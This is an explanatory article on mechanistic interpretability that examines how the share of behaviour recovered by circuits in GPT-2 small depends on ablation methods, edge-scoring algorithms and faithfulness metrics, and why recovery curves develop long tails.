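# Diminishing returns in circuit recovery and the long tail of small contributions

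## Circuits, ablation and the share of behaviour recovered

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes between its input and its output. Much of the work consists of finding circuits, which are subsets of the network's parts that researchers claim produce a particular behaviour, such as choosing a pronoun that agrees with a name. To test the claim, they switch off everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Automated methods can build a circuit part by part, starting with the most important, and the share of behaviour recovered then tends to rise steeply and flatten out. The last few percent can take thousands of further connections, each with a tiny effect. Whether this long tail shows that the network has no compact algorithm for the task depends in part on what the percentages measure.

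### The parts of a transformer

Most of the measurements are of transformers, the architecture of today's language models, and many are of a single model, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, very few by current standards, so researchers can run it thousands of times with different parts switched off.

GPT-2 small splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. The vector starts as a code for the token and its position, and twelve layers then add to it in turn. Each layer has twelve attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. An attention head moves information between tokens. It assigns weights to positions in the text so far, then adds transformed copies of the vectors at high-weight positions to the stream at the current position. An MLP layer works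 on one position at a time. It passes the vector through a hidden layer of neurons, each holding a single number, and adds the result back to the stream. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A logit is a raw score, which a last step converts into the probability that the token comes next.

Since every component adds its output to the same stream, each component's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph, with the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers as its components and an edge from each component to every later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges. This is more than 156 components would suggest, because each head has three separate inputs: a query and a key, which together set the attention weights, and a value,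 which supplies the content to copy. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) describes this convention, which also includes two extra nodes for the token input and the logits. The total consists of 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the logits.

Researchers also divide models into coarser parts, such as whole layers, or finer ones, such as single neurons or learned features. Learned features are directions in the network's activity that a second network has learned to pick out. A circuit's size is a count of whichever parts the researchers chose, so a count of heads can't be compared with a count of neurons.

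### Switching parts off

Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the task. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results with this method, because later components may rely on the average output as a constant, so a zero can disturb far more than the task. They preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation, also known as activation patching or an interchange intervention, uses the component's output from a run on a different, "corrupted" prompt, usually the same sentence with a crucial word changed. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, favour this method, citing the argument that zeros and means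 both push the network into states it would not reach on real text.

The choice of ablation method affects what ends up in a circuit. Mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies from prompt to prompt and leave constant information in place. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this with a tiny transformer that has a known program compiled into its weights. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". The program uses one edge only for the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation of that edge changes nothing and the edge drops out of the circuit, whereas zero ablation destroys the positions and the edge has to stay. Neither circuit is wrong, and which one to prefer depends on whether working out positions counts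 as part of the task.

Ablating one edge is gentler than ablating a whole component, because only the component at the receiving end gets the substitute value. In the scheme of Hanna and colleagues, each edge e from a component u to a component v has a switch i_e, set to 1 inside the circuit and 0 outside it, and the input of v becomes

input(v) = Σ [ i_e · z_u + (1 − i_e) · c_u ]

The sum runs over all edges into v, z_u is the output of u in the current run, and c_u is its output on the corrupted prompt. With every switch at 1, this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt, and setting every switch to 0 is equivalent to running the model on the corrupted prompt. When only some switches are on, the model still recomputes z_u during the run, so if the edges into u are off, z_u is computed from corrupted inputs. The effect of keeping an edge therefore depends on which edges upstream of it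 are also kept.

To test whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, researchers ablate the rest of the network and check that the behaviour remains. To test whether it is necessary, they ablate the circuit and check that the behaviour disappears. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a search for the circuits behind the concept of animacy, applies both tests and adds a control with randomly chosen edges. At the size where the circuit in GPT-2 first recovered 85% of the behaviour, the random edges recovered nothing, trailing the circuit by 87.6 percentage points.

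A circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary. Wang and colleagues imagine two identical sub-circuits that run in parallel, either of which could produce the answer if the other were removed. A component can also be necessary without being sufficient. Ablating the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small reverses the model's preference on the task they studied, but that layer could not do the task alone because it cannot move information from one word to another. The percentages below are sufficiency scores.

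### The formula

To turn sufficiency into a percentage one needs a score for the behaviour and two reference points. The usual score is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. It is positive when the model prefers the right answer, and it grows with the strength of the preference. The recovered share is then

F = (Y_circuit − Y_corrupt) / (Y_clean − Y_corrupt)

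where Y_clean is the score of the intact network, Y_corrupt the score with everything ablated, and Y_circuit the score with only the circuit left on. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, gives it in this form. Suppose that the intact network scores 3.5, the fully ablated one −0.5 and the circuit 2.9. The intact network stands 4.0 above the floor and the circuit 3.4 above it, so F = 3.4 / 4.0 = 85%. The floor matters a good deal. Had the ablated network scored 2.0, the same circuit would have recovered only 0.9 out of 1.5, or 60%.

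Researchers call this quantity faithfulness, though not all of them compute it the same way. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, uses the ratio because 0 then always means that the circuit recovers nothing beyond the empty circuit, and 1 means that it has the same logit difference as the full model. F can fall outside that range. Some components push against the right answer, so a circuit without them may score higher than the full model. F = 1 also doesn't guarantee that the circuit behaves like the full model in other respects, because it means only that the two match on one score, usually an average over many prompts.

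When a behaviour has no single pair of right and wrong answers, researchers can replace Y with the loss and report "loss recovered". The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better, but the same formula works because the numerator and denominator both change sign. If the loss is 3.0 for the intact network, 7.0 for the ablated one and 3.4 for the circuit, then F = (3.4 − 7.0) / (3.0 − 7.0) = 90%.

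Khadka measures recovery as 1 − KL/KL_cut. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities are from the intact network's, and KL_cut is its value with every edge cut. This is the general formula with Y_clean set to zero, since the intact network's divergence from itself is zero. The score is more demanding than the logit difference in one way, because it is lower if the circuit shifts probability among the other tokens, even when the gap between the two candidate answers is right.

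### A circuit found by hand

The best-studied example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification (IOI), which involves completing a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task can be solved by listing the names, removing the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Across 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. For their mean ablations, the researchers averaged activations over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which preserve the grammar but have no right answer.

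"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the circuit backwards from the output. The search began with heads that directly affected the logit difference, then moved to the heads that fed those heads, and so on down to the early layers. It produced seven groups of heads.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Leave a trace of the first "John" on the word after it |
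| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repeat by way of the trace that the previous token heads left |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Carry the signal to the last position and steer attention there away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
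| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are off |

That makes 26 heads out of 144. Most heads matter only at particular positions in the sentence, and counted as pairs of head and position the circuit is 1.1% of the total. (The abstract in the conference listing of *Interpretability in the Wild* speaks of 28 heads, but the full paper says 26 and names each of them in an appendix.)

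The circuit is usually reported as recovering 87% of the behaviour. Ablating every head outside it lowered the logit difference by 0.46, or 13%, from the intact model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues did not subtract the fully ablated score, so this is not quite F as defined above. The two should still be close, because with all heads set to their averages, no information about the two names can reach the last position, and the fully ablated score should be near zero. A bigger caveat is that they left the MLP layers intact throughout. Ablating all of those layers except the first drops the logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads can do the task only with MLP layers that the count leaves out.

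The 87% figure also depends on how it was measured. Miller and colleagues retested the same circuit and got higher figures when they ablated edges instead of whole heads, and lower ones when they used resample ablation or ablated at every token position. Some combinations of these choices gave more than 100%, and others less than 0%. Ablating specific edges at specific positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, gave a median well above 100%. Even with a fixed method, the result varied from sentence to sentence, with an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points.

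The missing 13% probably does not come from heads that the search overlooked, because a smaller circuit in the original paper recovered more of the score. Wang and colleagues tested a circuit of 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, with no negative or backup heads and fewer of the duplicate token and induction heads. It came within 0.1 of the intact score, recovering about 97%. Part of the reason is that the full circuit includes heads that lower the score. Without its two negative heads, it reaches 4.07, or 114% of the intact value.

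The smaller circuit is nonetheless the worse description of the network. The researchers tested this by deleting the same heads from a circuit and from the whole model and comparing the two scores, which should stay close if the circuit has left nothing out. For the 13-head circuit, the scores diverged even under random deletions. For the 26-head circuit, they stayed close under random deletions, but when the researchers searched for the most damaging deletions, they found sets that drove the scores apart by as much as 3.09, nearly the full original logit difference. Heads outside the 26 evidently matter once certain heads inside are gone.

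Contributions within the hand-found circuit are also very unequal, with a small tail of minor ones. When suitable other heads are turned off, removing the strongest duplicate token head lowers the logit difference by 1.30, while removing either of two backup heads lowers it by 0.04.

Another test gives a much smaller circuit. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, replaced the outputs of selected heads with those the same heads produce on a second prompt, and counted how often the model's answer changed to match the second prompt. In GPT-2 small, three heads are enough to change the answer more than 90% of the time, but no pair is. In five models with the same architecture and different random seeds, two heads are enough. So few heads are needed because the model has already done the earlier steps on the second prompt, and the selected heads only have to pass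 on the result.

The circuit for one short task in one small model can therefore have 3, 13 or 26 heads, and the share of behaviour recovered depends on the ablation method. What makes up the missing share, and does it bear on whether the network runs a compact algorithm?

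## How a recovery curve is built

A recovery curve plots the recovered share, F, for circuits of many sizes. The 26-head circuit for indirect object identification gives a single point on such a graph. To draw a curve, researchers score every edge by estimated importance, rank the edges, keep the top k, ablate the rest and measure F. Repeating the last three steps over a range of k gives F(k). Each step affects the shape of the curve, so a long tail can come from the method as well as from the network.

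### Scoring the edges

The direct way to score an edge is to ablate it alone, by replacing its value with the one from the corrupted prompt, and record how much the output changes. This takes one forward pass (a run of the model from input to output) per edge, or 32,491 passes per batch of prompts for GPT-2 small. Larger models have millions of edges.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* replaced most of those runs with estimates computed from gradients. A backward pass, the procedure that training uses to adjust a network, gives the gradient for every internal activation, which is the rate at which the output score changes as that activation changes. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the activation's clean and corrupted values estimates the effect of ablating it. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate these effects for the whole network. Nanda estimated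 a speed-up of about 30,000 times for scoring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. The estimates were decent for small parts, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the entire residual stream. He recommended using the method to generate hypotheses, then checking them with real ablations.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the idea to edges. For an edge from component u to component v, the attribution score is

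EAP(u→v) = (c_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

As before, z_u is the output of u on the clean prompt and c_u is its output on the corrupted one. L is a loss, usually the negated logit difference, and ∇_v L is its gradient with respect to the input of v, computed on the clean prompt. A positive score means that ablating the edge should make the model worse at the task.

EAP's estimate is a straight-line extrapolation, so it fails where the network's response is curved. Suppose an edge carries a single number, 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the model's task score is the smaller of that number and 1. Ablating the edge lowers the score from 1 to 0. But the score is flat around the clean value of 2, so the gradient there is zero and EAP estimates that ablating the edge has no effect.

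Hanna and colleagues fixed this with integrated gradients, in a method they call EAP-IG. They average the gradient over m points on the way from the corrupted input x′ to the clean input x:

EAP-IG(u→v) = (c_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v L(x′ + (j/m)(x − x′)), for j = 1, …, m

They use m = 5. If the number on the edge in the toy case moves in step with the input, the five points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The score has a slope of 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the average slope is 0.4. The estimated effect is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, compared with a true effect of 1. Averaging also makes it possible to use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as the loss. Plain EAP can't, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero on the clean prompt.

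EAP-IG gives each of the m gradients the same weight, although the activation may move much further in one step than in the next. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, introduce CEAP, which weights each gradient by how far the activation moves during that step. They prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP's scores always rank the branches in the order of their true effects, which integrated gradients can get wrong. CEAP's selected edges are also at least as consistent as EAP-IG's across batches of prompts from the same source.

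Better scoring does not remove the variation between sentence templates. When circuits for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small were computed separately for each prompt, they fell into two groups according to the template, and the groups shared almost no edges. Researchers normally average the scores over all prompts before ranking the edges. A recovery curve for a mixture of templates may therefore need both sets of edges before it levels off, even though each set would be enough for its own sentences.

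### From a ranking to a curve

Using the scores, Hanna and colleagues built circuits of 30 to 100 edges in steps of 10, then up to 1,000 in steps of 100, and went up to 2,000 if no smaller circuit was faithful. They deleted any component left with no inputs or no outputs, since it can't pass anything on, and measured F for what remained.

As an example of such a curve, suppose a network has six edges. Its logit difference is 0 when all of them are ablated, and each edge adds a fixed amount: +2.0, +1.0, −0.8, +0.5, +0.2 and +0.1. The intact network therefore scores 3.0. One can rank the edges by absolute effect, largest first, or by signed effect, from most positive to most negative.

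| k | Edge added (by absolute value) | F(k) | Edge added (by signed value) | F(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 | 67% | +2.0 | 67% |
| 2 | +1.0 | 100% | +1.0 | 100% |
| 3 | −0.8 | 73% | +0.5 | 117% |
| 4 | +0.5 | 90% | +0.2 | 123% |
| 5 | +0.2 | 97% | +0.1 | 127% |
| 6 | +0.1 | 100% | −0.8 | 100% |

The first curve falls at k = 3 because the third edge works against the right answer. The second rises above 100% because it adds that edge last. Both curves reach 100% at two edges, but only because the effects of the four missing edges happen to sum to zero. A statement such as "the circuit needs k edges for 90%" is therefore ambiguous. When edges are ranked by absolute value, the curve first reaches 90% at two edges but stays at or above 90% only from four edges onwards.

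Hanna and colleagues ranked edges by absolute value. They note that signed ranking would give circuits that perform better but would discard parts that matter because they suppress the answer. In a real network, the edges also affect one another's contributions.

Errors in the ranking also shape the curve. On indirect object identification, scores from real ablations soon gave circuits with F above 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6 when they used the logit difference. On subject–verb agreement, EAP recovered nothing until the circuit had 1,000 edges. It had given too low a score to an essential edge, the one from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, and many of the heads it chose had no inputs. At 100 and 200 edges, the clean-up step deleted the entire circuit. Other methods recovered much of the behaviour with fewer than 1,000 edges, so EAP's curve alone would overstate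 how many the task needs.

### Removing edges and training masks

Ranking scores each edge once, with the rest of the network intact. ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, instead starts from the full graph and removes edges. It visits the components in order from the output back to the input. At each one it ablates the incoming edges in turn, and it permanently removes an edge if the KL divergence from the intact model rises by less than a threshold τ. Each test therefore depends on the earlier removals. On the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

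The user of ACDC chooses the threshold τ, not the size of the circuit, so drawing a curve means running the algorithm at several thresholds. The threshold limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. At τ = 0.001, removing 30,000 edges could in principle raise the divergence by almost 30, which would destroy the behaviour. The result can also depend on the order in which the algorithm tries the edges, as Conmy and colleagues saw in one experiment.

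In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues choose all the edges in a single optimisation. They freeze the model and give each edge a mask value between 0 and 1, which sets the mix of clean and corrupted values on that edge. Gradient descent adjusts all the mask values together, so whether an edge is kept depends on its value alongside the others. The loss combines the KL divergence from the intact model with a penalty that pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. After training, they round each mask value to 0 or 1. Each target requires a separate training run, so the 500-edge circuit may not contain the 400-edge one, whereas circuits built from a ranking always contain the smaller ones.

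### An upper bound on the smallest circuit

GPT-2 small has 2^32,491 possible sets of edges, so all of these methods test only a tiny fraction of the possible circuits. If a curve reaches 90% at 1,000 edges, the smallest circuit that recovers 90% has at most 1,000 edges, but the curve provides no lower bound, so it might have 200. A short tail is therefore firm evidence that a small circuit is sufficient under the chosen score and ablation, but a long tail may only mean that the search was poor.

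Greedy removal can miss the smallest circuit by a wide margin, even in a trivial network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The network combines their outputs by exclusive-or (xor), under which two identical terms cancel. The components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, (x₁ xor x₂), (x₁ xor x₂) and (x₂ xor x₂). The identical pairs cancel and the last component is always 0, so the network outputs x₂.

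The first component alone would be enough. But an algorithm that removes one component at a time can delete only the last component. Removing either member of a cancelling pair leaves the other's effect uncancelled, which spoils the answer, so the algorithm stops with five components. To continue, it would have to remove both members of a pair together.

Hadad and colleagues use the example to separate several meanings of "minimal". A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single part breaks it, and subset-minimal if removing any group of parts breaks it. A subset-minimal circuit may still not be the smallest. In the example, the second and fourth components together compute x₂ and neither can do it alone, so that pair is subset-minimal even though a one-component circuit exists. Repeated greedy sweeps guarantee only local minimality, and the number of tests can grow with the square of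 the number of parts.

The gap also appears in GPT-2 small, where Khadka ran ACDC and EAP-IG on the same graph with the same measure of recovery. On indirect object identification, ACDC reached 90% with 211 edges, while greedy selection from EAP-IG scores needed 1,000. Finding the smaller circuit took 11,918 forward passes, while selection from ready-made scores takes almost none. On the later-year task the counts were closer, at 84 edges for ACDC and 100 for EAP-IG, so how much a low-compute ranking overstates the tail varies with the task.

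Training a mask, as Edge Pruning does, can shorten the tail further. On a version of indirect object identification with 30 sentence templates, Bhaskar and colleagues compared circuits that keep 3.4% of the edges of GPT-2 small, or roughly 1,100. The KL divergence from the intact model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. They report 0.69 for choosing at random between the two names. In another comparison, Edge Pruning matched ACDC's faithfulness and task performance while keeping 1.2% of the edges, compared with ACDC's 3.2%. Its advantage was much smaller on a single-template version of the task and on choosing a gendered pronoun, where simpler methods already did well.

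Edge Pruning was also applied to CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter code model whose graph has 3,872,820 edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". When the prompt contained instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges answered 79.25% of questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt contained three worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges, or 0.04% of the total, answered 87.25% correctly, compared with 89.25% for the full model.

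These circuits are very small, but accuracy is a lenient measure because it ignores how strongly the model prefers an answer. It also doesn't measure how often a circuit agrees with the full model, which was on 90% of prompts for the first circuit and 91.25% for the second. Since only two answers are possible, each circuit must have got some questions right that the full model got wrong. The experiment is good evidence that a small circuit can do most of this task in a larger model, but it doesn't establish how many more edges would be needed to remove the remaining disagreements.

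A more powerful search can choose edges more freely to match a score, which also makes it more likely to find a set that matches for the wrong reasons, as in the example where the effects of omitting two edges cancel. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit with perfect faithfulness can still misrepresent what the full model computes.

### Choosing a better replacement value

A circuit may also score badly because of what researchers put in place of the missing parts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways ablation does damage. It deletes information that the rest of the network needs, which is the effect researchers want to measure, and it can also insert false information, which the paper calls spoofing. An output copied from another prompt may carry the wrong name, or it may conflict with the outputs of the remaining components and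 put the network in a state that never occurred in training.

One way to reduce spoofing is to replace each ablated component's output with a constant, using gradient descent to find the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original. On average, this constant does at least as well as any other replacement that carries no information about the current prompt. For example, the expected loss of a randomly drawn value is an average of the losses from many constants, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best constant.

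When Li and Janson ablated single heads and MLP layers during indirect object identification, optimal ablation of the median component did only 33% as much damage as mean ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. By this measure, most of a typical component's apparent importance under mean or zero ablation came from the replacement value.

The same holds for whole circuits. They searched for the best circuit under each type of ablation and compared the results at 1,000 edges. The KL divergence with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with values from a matched corrupted prompt, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with values from a randomly drawn prompt. The gap was wider for smaller circuits. Some of the edges in a tail may therefore keep out misleading signals rather than carry information about the answer.

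The choice of ablation also affects how circuits found by hand compare with those found by search. Under the other ablations, a search could find circuits for indirect object identification with fewer edges than the manual one and 84–85% lower divergence. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improved on the manual one by only 29%. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, since the manual circuit came from a close study of the mechanism.

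One reservation about optimal ablation is that its constants are fitted to the task. They can supply anything that helps in every sentence, such as a general push towards names, but not information about which name is right in a particular sentence. The curve therefore shows how well the kept edges perform when the removed edges are set to the most favourable constants. That suits a study of how the model picks the right name, but it would hide the parts that make the model expect a name at all.

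### One number for a whole curve

To compare methods without settling on a circuit size, Mueller and colleagues reduce each curve to an area. Their benchmark, MIB, defines two, with k now standing for the fraction of edges kept:

CPR = ∫ F(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − F(k)| dk, both from k = 0 to 1

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line F = 1, and 0 is best. MIB uses both measures because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two aims, finding the parts that help with a task and finding all the parts that affect it. MIB measures F at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to 100%, and joins the points with straight lines. It counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, so circuits made of components or edges can be plotted on the same axis.

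CPR and CMD disagree on the six-edge example. Joining its points in the same way, starting from F = 0 at k = 0, gives a CPR of 0.79 for the absolute ranking and 0.97 for the signed one, so CPR favours the signed ranking. The CMDs are 0.21 and 0.25, so CMD favours the absolute ranking. CMD penalises the absolute ranking for the dip at the third edge, even though that edge is a real part of the network. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) identifies this as a limitation of CMD, because a method can score worse for correctly including strong negative components.

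Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a competition on MIB in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The results for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small include these:

| Method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| Stable edges, with a fixed share of positive ones | 0.02 | 1.89 |
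| Scores for whole paths from input to output | 0.02 | 2.24 |
| Average of three EAP variants and Edge Pruning | 0.03 | 2.43 |

The method in the third row repeatedly resamples the training prompts and discards edges whose scores keep changing sign. It then reserves part of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and fills the rest with the remaining edges whose scores are largest in absolute value.

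A CPR of 2.43 means that, averaged over circuit size, the circuits had more than twice the full model's logit difference, because they leave out edges that lower it. The CMD in the same row can't describe the same circuits, because a curve with an average height of 2.43 is on average at least 1.43 away from the line F = 1. A high CPR is therefore a sign of successful edge selection and has little to do with how closely a circuit reproduces the model.

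The CMDs make the problem look nearly solved partly because of the horizontal axis. The area gives every percent of the network equal weight, but the interesting circuits are all at the left edge. Of MIB's ten circuit sizes, the four smallest, up to 1% of the edges, together contribute 1.4% of the weight, while the two largest, at 50% and 100%, contribute 65%. Randomly chosen edges scored 0.75, almost exactly the score of a curve that stays at zero for every size up to half the network and then jumps to 1.

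Two hypothetical curves for GPT-2 small show that very different tails can have nearly the same CMD. The first curve reaches 90% recovery with 0.1% of the edges (about 32), stays there through 5% (about 1,600), and reaches 100% at the next size, 10%. The second is at zero with 0.5% of the edges and at 100% with 1% (about 325). Recovering the last 10% of the behaviour takes well over a thousand extra edges in the first case and fewer than 200 in the second. Their CMDs are 0.007 and 0.0065, and both would appear in the table as 0.01.

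A high CMD is easier to interpret. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, the lowest CMD that Arad and colleagues list for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 is 0.18. Circuit sizes up to 10% of the edges carry only 15% of the weight, so they would contribute at most 0.15 even if F were 0 at all of them. Unless the small circuits did worse than nothing or overshot badly, circuits with a fifth or a half of all the edges must still have differed noticeably from the full model. We can learn almost nothing from a low CMD about how many edges it takes to recover the last 10%. Measuring that requires the number of edges at which each curve crosses 80%, 90% or 95%.

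## What each further percent costs in edges

In a single-author preprint of September 2026, Elimadi reports F(k) for indirect object identification at sixteen circuit sizes, from one edge to all 32,491. The preprint also gives these crossings, the first sizes at which the curve reaches 70%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%. Elimadi mainly wanted to test whether a model whose internal representations are easier to take apart also has smaller circuits, and so trained models that differ in their representations but do the task equally well. Comparing these models also shows how much the tail can vary on the same task.

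### Two models with the same skill

Both main models start from the released GPT-2 small and train on a further billion tokens of web text, in the same order. The standard model continues to train on predicting the next token. The robust model's training loss comes half from the ordinary text and half from text whose token vectors an attack has distorted. The attack takes ten steps of gradient ascent to find the small change to the token vectors that most harms the predictions. Each vector can change by at most 10% of the average vector length.

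After training, the same attack raised the loss by 1.64 in the standard model and by 0.36 in the robust one. On 1,000 test sentences, the standard model ranked the right name higher 99.6% of the time and the robust model 99.4%. Neither model is the original GPT-2 small, so their circuit sizes may not match those measured on the original.

Elimadi scored the edges with EAP-IG on 200 sentences and ranked them by absolute score. The corrupted prompts were the same sentences with the two names swapped. These are the first circuit sizes to reach each level:

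| Recovered share | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

For the standard model, 1,000 edges are 3% of the graph, 4,000 are 12% and 16,000 are 49%.

### The price of a percentage point

In the standard model, the first 70 percentage points require about 7 edges each. Going from 85% to 90% requires 3,000 more edges, or 600 per point. Going from 90% to 95% requires 2,400 edges per point, more than 300 times the average over the first 70.

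These figures for edges per percentage point are rough, because Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes and the size reported for each crossing is an upper bound. The circuit with 2,000 edges was below 90% and the one with 4,000 had reached it, so the curve may have crossed 90% anywhere in between. Likewise, it may have crossed 95% anywhere between 8,000 and 16,000 edges. If the curve rises steadily between the tested sizes, a percentage point requires between 200 and 700 edges from 85% to 90%, and between 800 and 2,800 from 90% to 95%. The number of edges per point still increases, but by an uncertain factor.

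The table below gives F(k) as a percentage, from 128 edges upwards, for indirect object identification (IOI) and the later-year task. The values come from an appendix to the preprint.

| Edges kept | IOI, standard | IOI, robust | Later year, standard | Later year, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 13 | −9 | 88 | 88 |
| 256 | 32 | 20 | 92 | 94 |
| 512 | 73 | 61 | 89 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 91 | 93 | 89 |
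| 2,000 | 89 | 97 | 94 | 99 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 92 | 87 | 99 |
| 8,000 | 91 | 98 | 97 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 98 | 99 | 97 | 100 |
| 32,491 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On IOI, the number of edges the standard model needs for each additional point rises, falls and then rises again. It is about 500 between 1,000 and 2,000 edges, 2,000 over the next doubling and 4,000 over the one after that. The last two figures are especially imprecise because each rests on a gain of a single rounded point. Between 8,000 and 16,000 edges, the curve gains seven points, so the number falls to about 1,100 edges per point. The last two points take roughly 8,200 edges each. The average of 2,400 edges per point between 90% and 95% therefore covers a long plateau in the curve followed by a late rise.

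The average of 7 edges a point over the first 70 points counts from zero, but small circuits score below zero on this task. With 32 edges, the standard model's F is −108%, so the circuit favours the wrong name much more strongly than the fully ablated network does. Elimadi thinks this is probably because ranking edges by absolute score lets in some that work against the right answer. Between 32 and 512 edges, F climbs 181 points, at fewer than 3 edges a point. Edges that lead nowhere also weaken the small circuits. When Elimadi rebuilt the circuits with a rule that keeps every edge connected, the area under the curve grew.

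A percentage point of faithfulness also represents a larger share of the logit difference here than it did for the hand-found circuit. Swapping the names makes the other name correct, so the corrupted score should be close to the negative of the clean score. On that scale, F = 50% means no preference between the names, F = 85% means the circuit keeps about 70% of the intact logit difference, and F = 90% means it keeps about 80%. Wang and colleagues' hand-found circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, which would be roughly 93% on Elimadi's scale. The 1,000-edge circuit with F = 85% has therefore lost more than a quarter of the model's preference for the right name.

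### A shorter tail from adversarial training

The robust model reached 90% with a quarter as many edges as the standard model, and 95% with an eighth as many. The advantage appeared in other training runs too. Elimadi trained six models for robustness, using attacks of different strengths. All six reached 95% at 2,000 edges, though two failed the checks for genuine robustness. In another pair of models, trained on a different collection of web text, the standard model reached 95% at 8,000 edges and the robust one at 2,000.

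Models with the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy can therefore have very different tails. This matters for the question of compact algorithms because it means the task itself doesn't require the standard model's 16,000 edges. The shorter tail was a by-product of adversarial training, which has no term that rewards small circuits, unlike methods that train a network to have few non-zero weights.

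The size of the gap between the robust and standard models depends on how a crossing is defined. The robust model's curve reaches 97% at 2,000 edges, drops to 92% at 4,000, and stays above 95% only from 8,000. The standard model's curve reaches 95% at 16,000 and does not fall below that afterward. If a crossing counts only when all larger circuits also stay at or above the threshold, the eightfold gap at 95% shrinks to a factor of two, which is one step on the grid. The fourfold gap at 90% is unchanged. Elimadi ran each measurement once, on one set of 200 prompts, and did not retrain the standard model with other random seeds. The two standard models differ from each other by a factor of two at 95%, though they were also trained on different text.

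The tail may also be shorter because the edges are ranked better, not because the circuit is smaller. Adversarial training flattens the network's response to changes in the token vectors, so EAP-IG's gradient estimates may be more accurate on the robust model. Elimadi therefore limits the claim to the smallest circuit that one fixed algorithm finds. Running ACDC or Edge Pruning on both models could check this, since these methods found much smaller circuits than greedy selection did in the original GPT-2 small.

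Summarizing each model by the area under its F(k) curve would have hidden the robust model's advantage. Elimadi computed this area with edges on a logarithmic axis, which gives every doubling of the circuit's size the same weight. The standard model scored 0.87 and the robust one 0.60, because the standard model does better at most sizes between 64 and 512 edges. MIB uses a linear axis, which gives more weight to larger circuits.

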